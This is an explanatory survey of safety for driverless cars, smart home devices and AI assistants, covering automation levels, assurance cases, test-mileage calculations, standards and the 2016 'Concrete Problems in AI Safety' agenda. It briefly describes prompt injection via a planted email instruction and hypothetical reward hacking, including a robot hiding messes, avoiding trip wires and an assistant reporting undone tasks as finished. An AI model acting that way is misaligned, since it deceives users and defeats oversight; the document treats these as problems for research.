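# Advanced AI in self-driving cars, connected devices and digital assistants: the safety problems expected and the record so far

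## The three kinds of product and the terms used to judge their safety

Self-driving cars, internet-connected household devices and digital assistants are consumer products that use artificial intelligence (AI) to act in people's everyday surroundings. A driverless taxi steers through traffic, a smart lock opens a front door, and an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa answers requests and can carry some of them out. From about 2014, researchers predicted that advanced AI would reach the public through these products and warned of what could go wrong. Engineers, regulators and courts have since had to consider what evidence would show that such a product is safe enough and who has to supply it.

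### Strong AI

In its best-known sense, set out in John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), "strong AI" is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying minds. His distinction has no bearing on product safety, because the danger to a pedestrian depends on how a car behaves, whether or not its software understands anything. Later writers used "strong AI" for systems that match or beat people over a broad range of mental work, which many now call artificial general intelligence. Products on sale in 2026 fall between such systems and narrow tools. The software in a driverless taxi copes with traffic that no programmer foresaw in detail, but it can only drive. A language model, trained on vast quantities of text, can draft a letter, write a program and operate a web browser, though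 its reliability varies from task to task.

### Cars and the levels of driving automation

An automated car has cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Its software identifies the objects around the car, predicts how they will move and selects a path, and motors then turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The usual terms for such cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. Under the standard, the driving task includes steering, speed control, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. A system's level of automation depends on who performs that task, who takes over when something breaks, and where the system can work.

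The last of these is the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which makers design a system to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within its stated conditions. The term covers Levels 3 to 5.

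| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment | Drives throughout | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays ready to act | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | Does the whole task within its domain | May look away, but must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
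| 4 | Does the whole task within its domain and reaches a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Does the whole task wherever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger | None exists |

Carmakers and journalists usually call Level 2 systems "driver assistance", although SAE gives that name to Level 1. At Level 2 the human must watch the road and remains responsible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that drivers become less attentive because supervising is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much.

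Level 3 has proved hard to sell. Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements for Drive Pilot in December 2021 and offered it in Germany from May 2022, at first only in dense traffic below 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. A later version ran at up to 95 km/h but needed good weather and a vehicle ahead. The driver could check a phone and had ten seconds to take over when the system sounded a request, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). In the United States, the system cost $2,500 a year and worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026, and BMW has dropped Level 3 as well, according to electrive's *Following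 Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Accounts of Mercedes's next step conflict. The company plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, according to Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech*. Auto.cz's account seems better supported. It cites named executives who say that a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development, though without a date.

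A feature's SAE level, which the manufacturer assigns, describes what the feature is designed to do, not how safe it is. SAE states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is engaged still has the duty to take over, because the design assigns it to them. A higher level also does not mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way, while a Level 3 car in open traffic and bad weather must handle far harder conditions. SAE rejects fractional or qualified levels, so "Level 2++", Mercedes's label for its newest driver assistance, has no defined meaning beyond Level 2. SAE also advises against the term "self-driving", because people use it both for cars without a driver and for cars that need one.

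When a driverless vehicle meets a situation its software cannot handle, staff at a distance can give it information or advice, which is known as remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of a large object, a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag, and the assistant clears the car to proceed. The automated system still drives the car. If the remote person steers or brakes in real time, SAE calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation. Safety comparisons for driverless taxis generally use rider-only miles, the distance cars cover with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle.

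### Connected devices and digital assistants

A connected device is a physical product with sensors or motors that exchanges data over the internet. Together, such devices make up the Internet of Things. In a smart lock, for example, a sensor registers whether the bolt is out, a keypad or radio chip receives the owner's code, and a small processor checks the code and runs the motor that moves the bolt. When the owner taps "unlock" on a phone away from home, the command commonly goes first to a cloud service, meaning servers that the maker runs or rents. Software there checks the account and forwards the command to the lock. The maker sends updates the same way. The lock may therefore depend on a remote data centre and on the maker's willingness to keep paying for it.

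Many connected devices contain no AI. In those that do, a model interprets sensor readings, such as a doorbell camera's picture of a visitor. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two long-standing obstacles to interpreting such readings. People often cannot make sense of raw sensor data, so they struggle to label enough of it for training, and a model trained in one setting often fails in another. The second problem is generally called distribution shift, meaning that the situations a model encounters in use differ from those it was trained on. A fall detector trained on healthy young volunteers, for example, might miss the slower fall of an 85-year-old. Large models with broader training data ease both obstacles, but Wei and colleagues point out that this data rarely includes sensor readings and that the models can still produce confident but false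 statements about them.

A digital assistant is software that takes spoken or written requests and answers or acts for a user. The early voice assistants, such as Apple's Siri and the first versions of Alexa, turned speech into text, matched the text to a request type on a list prepared by programmers, and ran the matching routine. They could set a timer or play a song, but a request that was not on the list failed. An assistant built on a language model needs no such list and accepts almost any wording. If developers connect the model to tools, its output can include instructions that other software executes, such as sending a message, opening a web page or unlocking the front door.

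An assistant of this kind is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop in which it takes in information, plans, acts through a tool, checks the outcome, and updates its memory or methods. For example, to arrange a plumber's visit, an agent might read the plumber's email, find a free hour in the user's calendar, send a confirmation and schedule the front door to unlock. If it misreads the date in the email, the door will unlock on the wrong day even if the agent carries out every later step correctly. Qi and colleagues think the main difference between an agent and a chat program is that a small early error can grow through such a chain of steps into an action with real effects.

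A third party could also plant an instruction in the plumber's email for the assistant to forward the user's other mail. This is called prompt injection, in which a language model receives text or other content as data but follows it as an instruction. The attack may produce only misleading text in a chat program, but it can expose private data or trigger irreversible actions when the target is an agent with tools.

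### Hazard, safety, security and assurance

A smart lock can fail on safety or on security. If its motor jams during a kitchen fire and the family cannot get out, the lock has failed on safety, because it contributed to harm that nobody intended. If a burglar buys the owner's password and opens the door from a phone, the lock has failed on security, which is protection against people who set out to misuse a product. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the product will behave acceptably in use, and for the lock it has to cover both kinds of failure. For the jam, the evidence might include records of thousands of openings in heat and frost, and an inside handle that works without the motor. For the burglary, it might include a report from testers hired to try to break in, and a second check that someone with only a stolen password cannot pass.

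The two aims can conflict. A lock that releases its bolt when the battery dies lets the family out, but it also lets a burglar in. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) groups both aims under dependability and describes how engineers pursue it, starting with hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm. The jammed bolt is a hazard even if no fire ever starts. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and then look again, because each remedy can create new hazards, such as a sprinkler system that fails. From the list they derive requirements, such as "a person inside can always open the door". They then check that the detailed specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished product matches the specification, and that any leftover part, such as the unused functions in a borrowed software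 library, does no harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards for automated vehicles have adopted the idea. The main claim might be that the lock will not trap anyone. Smaller claims support it, such as that the handle works without power and that no update can disable the handle, and each of these rests on test records, measurements or analysis. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of the product in general. Bloomfield and Rushby use the wider term "assurance case" for an argument of the same form that may also cover security or other properties.

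Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system is as safe as aviation authorities require. The authorities want catastrophic faults in airliners to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of a fleet, which works out at about one per billion flying hours. If engineers test a system for *n* hours without a failure, and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will survive another *n* hours is only about one half. To support the aviation figure by testing alone, they would need around a billion hours without a failure, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

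Cars have a worse record, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States. A target of one death per billion miles would be about ten times better, or one death in 40 million hours of driving at an average of 25 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will demand far more, perhaps a hundred or a thousand times the safety of human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, who said as head of Volkswagen that a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. That is a judgement about what the public will tolerate, and other people may accept a lower standard.

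Aircraft makers can get around the arithmetic because they understand their designs. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, then *n* hours without failure make roughly 10*n* more failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand hours of testing can support the first hundred thousand hours of service, and the record from that service supports the next stage. This approach does not work well for software that learns, because engineers cannot fully explain why a neural network works. Nobody writes out its rules; training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can understand. A lock's inside handle is such a guard, but a guard for a car would have to recognise other vehicles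 and pedestrians, which itself takes machine learning.

### What the three products share

Buyers of cars, locks and digital assistants may never read the manual, whereas airline pilots train for a particular type of aircraft and follow its procedures. The maker's safety evidence therefore has to cover users who misunderstand the product, trust it too much or lend it to a teenager. Some of the risk also falls on people who did not buy the product, such as a cyclist next to a driverless taxi, a guest in front of a doorbell camera or a friend whose emails an assistant reads. They never agreed to take part, and most have no way to opt out.

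Makers also keep changing these products after the sale. An update can fix a fault overnight. Under US vehicle law, a recall is the maker's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and that remedy may be only a software update. But updates can also introduce faults, and a year of trouble-free service with one version is evidence for the safety of the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

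Finally, thousands or millions of units run the same software or depend on the same service, so one fault can affect many of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each of 100,000 locks fails on one day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about ten locks fail on an average day, which locksmiths can handle. If the failures all come from one fault in the shared cloud service, all 100,000 locks fail together about once in 27 years. The average failure rate is the same, but a city doesn't have enough locksmiths to open that many locks at once. Common-cause failures also make backups less effective. Two independent computers that each fail in one hour out of 10,000 will both be down in the same hour only once in 100 million hours on average, but two that run the same faulty program on the same input will fail together every time the fault appears. Engineers reduce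 the danger by building the backup differently from the main system and by sending each update to a small number of units before the rest.

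## What researchers expected, 2014–2018

Researchers described most of these dangers before the products were common. In 2016 driverless cars were mainly test vehicles with an engineer on board, and nearly all home robots were vacuum cleaners. Computer scientists mostly predicted how such products would fail. Forecasts of when they would arrive came from companies and commentators.

### The research priorities of 2015

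Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the work they thought necessary in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an early list of problems that grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *AI Magazine* first printed the article in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. The article divides the task of making AI behave as intended into four areas. Verification means proving that a system satisfies a formal requirement. Validity means ensuring that the system does not behave badly even though it satisfies that requirement. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can correct it once it is running.

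A proof about an AI system takes the form "if the surroundings satisfy assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a car, φ might be that every obstacle shows up on at least one sensor, and ψ that the car never hits an obstacle. Even if the proof is valid, the car can still be dangerous or useless. If some obstacle shows up on no sensor, φ is false and the proof does not apply. If ψ does not also require the car to travel, the car can satisfy it by never leaving the garage.

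Russell and colleagues illustrate a badly chosen requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner. If it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Nobody can catch this mistake with a proof, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

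Engineers had already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. Cars and robots are harder to verify because their designers have only partial knowledge of the surroundings. The statistical guarantees available for learning software needed impractically large samples. Russell and colleagues suggested that it might be practical to prove only that a system acts correctly given what it knows. Such a proof would give pedestrians little protection, because it could still hold for a car that failed to detect them.

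They also wanted research on how a car and its driver should hand control to each other, and on liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The families of people who still died could sue, while nobody could identify the people the cars had saved.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

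In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked at how machine-learning systems could cause accidents. They thought practical problems with existing techniques were a more productive subject than superintelligent machines, which had been the focus of public discussion. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), called the problems minor for now but important for future systems.

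The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Such a robot might use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and increasingly chooses the actions that earn more reward.

Negative side effects are damage that a system does because its reward covers only part of what people care about. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage sockets, walls and much else. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. The simplest penalty is the distance between the room's current state and its starting state. But the robot would then also resist changes that people make, perhaps by putting every chair back where it first stood. A better penalty compares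 the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

A car has the same difficulty, since stopping is not always harmless. A driverless taxi rewarded only for avoiding collisions might stop in its lane whenever it was unsure and block a fire engine. A thermostat rewarded only for low bills might let the pipes freeze, and an assistant told to clear a user's morning might cancel a hospital appointment.

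Amodei and colleagues also suggested limiting a system's power to do damage, even damage it has no reason to do. They preferred that the robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Similarly, an assistant that arranges a plumber's visit should not have access to the user's bank account. Such power is hard to measure, though. The measure they examined tracks how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, so a button that cuts electricity to a million homes scores only one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice, which is the same score a command that unlocks a front door would get.

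In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and objected that companies sometimes knowingly accept harm to outsiders. They cited a class action against Netflix over the exposure of private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. A more complete reward function would not have prevented the exposure, because the company had chosen the trade-off.

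Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no messes, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. If the designers notice that the office is cleaner on days when the robot uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt has the same fault. If engineers scored a car only on passenger comfort, it might avoid braking hard even for a child. A doorbell camera could get a perfect score for avoiding false alarms by never raising an alarm, and an assistant could earn credit for tasks it had not done by reporting them as finished.

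Amodei and colleagues conceded that designers of simple systems can often correct such faults without much harm, but they expected more trouble from complex agents that act over longer periods. A cap on the reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, but several different rewards together might be harder to cheat. They also proposed "trip wires", loopholes that engineers plant and monitor, though a capable system might recognise and avoid them.

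Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when a full check of its work takes too much time or effort to do often. The robot's ideal reward might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. In practice, the robot would have to learn from a sign that is easier to check, such as visible dirt, and it could earn that reward by hiding a mess under the rug. One remedy is to supply the true reward occasionally and let the robot learn which of the easier signs predict it. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested giving a program its reward in a random 10% of trials and seeing whether it learned nearly as well as it would with a reward in every trial.

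Engineers can likewise review only a little of what a fleet of cars does, and if they look only at crashes, they overlook near misses. The maker of a fall detector will hear from customers about false alarms but may never learn of a fall that the device missed. A user who approves an assistant's work after reading only the assistant's own summary may miss errors that the summary leaves out. Raji and Dobbe found a real case in medicine, IBM's Watson cancer adviser. Privacy law kept patient records from its developers, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on the tool over five years, and the programme closed without any physician confident enough to use it on actual patients.

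A learning system must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict, and safe exploration means doing so without serious harm. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can often guard against the worst dangers with fixed rules, such as one that makes a learning helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for systems with too many possible disasters to list. Their suggestions included practice in simulation and within limits where the system can recover from any mistake.

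A heating controller that learns by trial and error could let an infant's bedroom get too cold, and a digital assistant could run a delete command to learn what it does. For cars, Raji and Dobbe count testing on public roads as exploration, because it puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk to collect data. They cite deaths in 2016 and 2018. In those cases, US investigators put more weight on poor safeguards around the human driver than on the software's mistakes, and work on learning algorithms alone would not have corrected those safeguards.

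The fifth problem is distribution shift, in which a system faces conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Misplaced confidence makes such mistakes worse. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that they did badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. The paper therefore calls for systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask for help.

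If engineers know how conditions in use differ from those in the training data, one statistical remedy is to weight each training example by how often its situation occurs in use, divided by how often it occurs in the training data. If rain at night makes up 1% of a car's training data but 10% of driving in a new city, each example of it counts ten times. If snow never appears in the training data, no weight can replace the missing examples. If a situation appears but is much rarer in training than in use, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted examples and becomes unreliable. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given situation is the same in training and in use, which Amodei and colleagues consider a strong and untestable assumption.

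Distribution shift can also make safety checks fail. A trained model that checks whether the route ahead is clear may be wrong, without any warning, in conditions its training did not cover. For the same reason, a security camera might miss an intruder in fog, and a voice assistant might confidently mishear a command in a noisy kitchen.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations to people, including speech systems, had fairly limited potential for harm. They considered systems with direct control over the world more dangerous. Developers have since given digital assistants some of that control by connecting them to email, browsers and locks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) returns to the five problems and the cleaning robot in its discussion of AI safety.

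### Products that change after approval

A product free of all these faults when approved could develop them later. Alan Winfield, an engineer who had spent much of his career on safety systems, pointed out in January 2017 that certification assumes a system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour, which invalidates its certificate, so aircraft autopilots do not learn. He also raised the opacity of neural networks, which he called the black box problem. Winfield thought safety would require slower development and probably a law against driverless cars without a certified autopilot, although standards for certifying one did not yet exist.

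A reader replied that the learning need not happen on the road, because engineers can freeze the software, test it and release it, then use data from the field to train the next version. Winfield agreed that this solves the learning problem but said that the black box problem remains. The reader also thought it would be good if a car braked in some unconventional way and stopped in half the usual distance. Winfield said he would be very worried by such a car if nobody understood why it braked that way.

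Tesla already worked much as the reader proposed. As Raji and Dobbe describe, it trained new models on data from customers' cars and then updated all its vehicles.

In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018) objected to Tesla updating its cars monthly when standards for critical systems allow no change after sale. Aircraft makers follow this rule so strictly that they buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production.

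Sifakis doubted that this rigour could be maintained in products that depend on the internet. Engineers had built internet services ad hoc, most protocols in large systems cannot guarantee a reply within a fixed time, and a carefully designed product can fail because of a flaw in a larger system it connects to. Aviation's methods are expensive and suit only small systems, of perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code. He was less concerned about ordinary consumer services than about transport, power grids and health care, where machines respond to one another too quickly for people to take part.

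He concluded that engineers could not guarantee at the design stage that even critical systems in the Internet of Things would be free of flaws. He proposed that such systems gather knowledge and adapt as they run. Winfield's objection applies to this proposal, because a system that adapts in service is no longer the one the authorities approved.

### Forecasts with dates

In 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* forecast how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. A panel of 17 experts wrote the report for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel expected cars to drive better than people and traffic jams to become obsolete, according to AI100's *Overview* of the report. It also expected self-driving cars to eliminate one of the biggest causes of accidental death and injury in the United States (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger,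 2016).

Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Transportation (Annotated)*, thought transport would be one of the first fields in which the public had to trust AI with a critical task, and that the experience would strongly influence opinion of AI in general. The panel was unsure whether partly automated cars had a future, because drivers who grew confident in them would pay less attention to the road. In *Interacting with People*, Stone and colleagues explain that they expected designers to build models of human attention into vehicles. The panel also asked who is responsible when a self-driven car crashes, a question Marc Airhart quoted in his account of the report.

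The panel was more cautious about homes. Sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners had gone into service, but in *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, Stone and colleagues noted that early hopes for other home robots had not been met. Real houses have stairs, and people would pay for few jobs besides vacuuming. Their *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* predicted that cloud services would speed up software releases and let robots learn from data gathered in many homes, and that robot arms might be usable in homes "perhaps around 2025". The panel saw no general-purpose AI and assumed that each application would need years of specialised work. Language models have since shown that assumption to be wrong for assistants.

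Others predicted much earlier dates for cars, and they had some grounds for optimism. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and no team finished. By 2016 Google's test cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles.

On 2 June 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called autonomous driving "a solved problem" and said it was probably less than two years away. Sifakis quotes the remark as fallacious optimism, because AI can make a car more autonomous without reducing the flaws in its design. Two years later, Tesla's cars still needed a driver to watch the road. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen scaled back their plans, according to *Self-driving car*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

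In *Moving forward*, a Brookings Institution paper, West (2016) expected driverless cars to enter the market between 2016 and 2021. He was right if a taxi service counts, because Waymo was selling rides in Phoenix, Arizona, before the end of that period, but nobody could buy a driverless car.

Industry experts had also forecast ten million fully self-driving cars on the road by the end of 2020, a prediction Stanford Magazine used as a headline, *In Two Years There Could Be 10 Million Self Driving Cars*. Streetsblog's *Was 2020 the Year Driverless Cars Became Inevitable* (2020) put the actual number at zero, overlooking Waymo's small fleet in metropolitan Phoenix. In April 2020, industry insiders said the economic downturn and delays to road testing could set back the commercial debut of self-driving cars by four to six years. Uber gave up its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora that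 December, after reportedly losing hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology.

Stanford Magazine also printed a forecast that passenger vehicles on American roads would drop from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. That date, like the Stanford panel's, has not arrived yet.

### Expectations to compare with the record

These predictions and the way the products work suggest eight expectations. The sixth and seventh are partly inferred, because writers at the time described the conditions for such failures more clearly than the failures themselves.

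1. Designers will specify goals that leave out something important, and products will do harm while meeting those goals.
2. Products will fail in conditions unlike those of their training, often without any sign that they are out of their depth.
3. People whose job is to supervise automation will stop paying attention and will not take over in time.
4. Makers will be unable to prove safety by testing alone before release, as calculations of the mileage required also suggested from 2016.
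5. Intruders will take control of cars and devices over the internet, as the Mirai software did with household devices in 2016.
6. A single bad update or failed service will disable or endanger many units at once.
7. Assistants with access to messages, accounts or locks will take actions that their users did not authorise.
8. Products will arrive later than their makers announced, as the self-driving cars due by 2018, 2020 and 2021 did.

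## How the safety of a learning machine can be shown, 2016–2022

### How many miles are enough

In 2016 developers relied heavily on test drives to judge their cars, and they presented the results to Congress. Google's 55 cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research institute RAND, is the best-known calculation of how far such cars would have to drive before their record gave any evidence about deaths.

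In 2013 road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose a driverless car causes deaths at a rate of *R* per mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *R*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which for a very small *R* is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*). Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *R* if a car with rate *R* would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1/20 gives

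*n* = ln(20)/*R* ≈ 3/*R*

For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. The fleet of 100 cars would cover only about 1.8 million miles between monthly updates, so strictly the count would restart long before it reached 275 million. Miles driven in dry Phoenix are also poor evidence of how safely the cars would drive in Boston snow. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, defended the calculation in a message that Jones (2025)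 quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but he too said that the car and the way people use it must not change.

Matching human drivers is also a modest goal. The distances grow when testers want to measure the death rate or show an improvement, as these results from Kalra and Paddock illustrate:

| What the test drives must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
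|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so a gap of 25 is barely large enough to be convincing. A 5% improvement would produce a smaller gap over the same distance, so detecting it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same fleet.

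Even these figures are based on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and known. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a self-driving car that is safer than today's human drivers may not be safer than those a decade later. The rate also includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. If testers leave motorcycles out, the human rate falls and the required test distance increases.

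Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Injuries and crashes are common enough to count, and driverless taxis have since driven far enough to allow comparisons of injuries. But they drove most of those miles after release, with members of the public in the cars and on the streets around them. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot schemes that share liability, and regulations that change as evidence arrives, though they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes early release as a gamble. The cars might improve faster and save more lives overall, or a crash might cause a public backlash that stops the industry.

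### Requirements that nobody can write down

Carmakers already had a way to argue for safety without driving billions of miles. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers identify hazards, turn them into requirements and write code to meet those requirements, testing each stage against the document it came from. They also rate how much rigour each safety goal needs, from A (lowest) to D (highest). For example, to handle errors at level C, the standard highly recommends software that loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once. At level D it also highly recommends an independent second system running in parallel.

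This method needs requirements that engineers can write down and trace through to the code. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that machine learning breaks this traceability. Engineers can write "identify pedestrians" as a general requirement, but they cannot turn it into a complete specification. A rule about two legs and an upright posture leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child crouching over a ball. People learn such categories partly from examples. A training set takes the place of the missing specification, but it is always incomplete, so a model can match every example in it and still fail to recognise the next pedestrian.

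For this reason, Salay and colleagues thought that perception might require machine learning, and that the standard should relax its demand for a complete specification of perception tasks. Engineers could still write partial specifications. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall would let the software reject a taller "pedestrian" as a false alarm. But the rule doesn't help when the software misses a real pedestrian, which is the more dangerous error.

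They also went through the standard's 75 software techniques. Of these, 34 cover individual units of code, and about 40% of those do not apply to a trained model. One is a rule against using the same variable name twice, which makes code easier to check but has no equivalent in a neural network. Others still apply. For example, engineers can deliberately damage a network by breaking links or changing its numbers at random, then observe how the rest of the car responds.

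Retraining also complicates assessment, because even with the same data it can produce a network that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure. An assessor's work on the old network may therefore be of little use for the new one. Salay and colleagues recommended using machine learning only for separate components. They advised against a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, a design that some carmakers have since pursued.

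Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, listed learning as one of five obstacles to using ISO 26262 for driverless cars. Another is the absence of a driver, because engineers normally rate a hazard partly by how well the driver could control it. A car also cannot just shut down at motorway speed when something breaks, so it needs enough working equipment to reach a safe stop. Some planning programs make random choices, so a repeated test may give a different result. In slides on the same subject, Koopman and Wagner described the requirements of a learned system as "implicit in training data", where an assessor cannot read them. Their remedies included starting in easy conditions and adding harder ones in stages, and pairing complicated driving software with a simpler safety monitor.

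*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for trained components and proposed new requirements to fill gaps, but it described the understanding of safe machine learning as in its infancy.

### What later standards added

ISO 26262 also does not cover harm that occurs when nothing malfunctions. A camera may work as designed yet fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to the limits of sensors and software, and to foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are already known and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. They correct the known dangers, then look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. According to *AI and Functional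 Safety* (Simkin, 2023), the standard has an annex on machine learning. The standard gives engineers a method of searching for unknown dangers, but they still cannot count the situations they have not thought of, and estimating the remaining danger from road tests requires the same enormous distances.

The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics the case must cover, including the learned components, maintenance and how the maker will respond to incidents after release. It doesn't require a minimum mileage or a particular road test, so a maker can choose evidence that suits its vehicle. However, a weak argument may pass if the assessor is not expert or critical enough.

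Neither standard explains in detail how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) provides a method. It has six stages, in which engineers define the model's role in the larger system, set its safety requirements, collect data, train the model, verify it, and install it. Each stage produces evidence, and reusable argument patterns show how that evidence supports the safety claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 documents or other pieces of evidence in the process.

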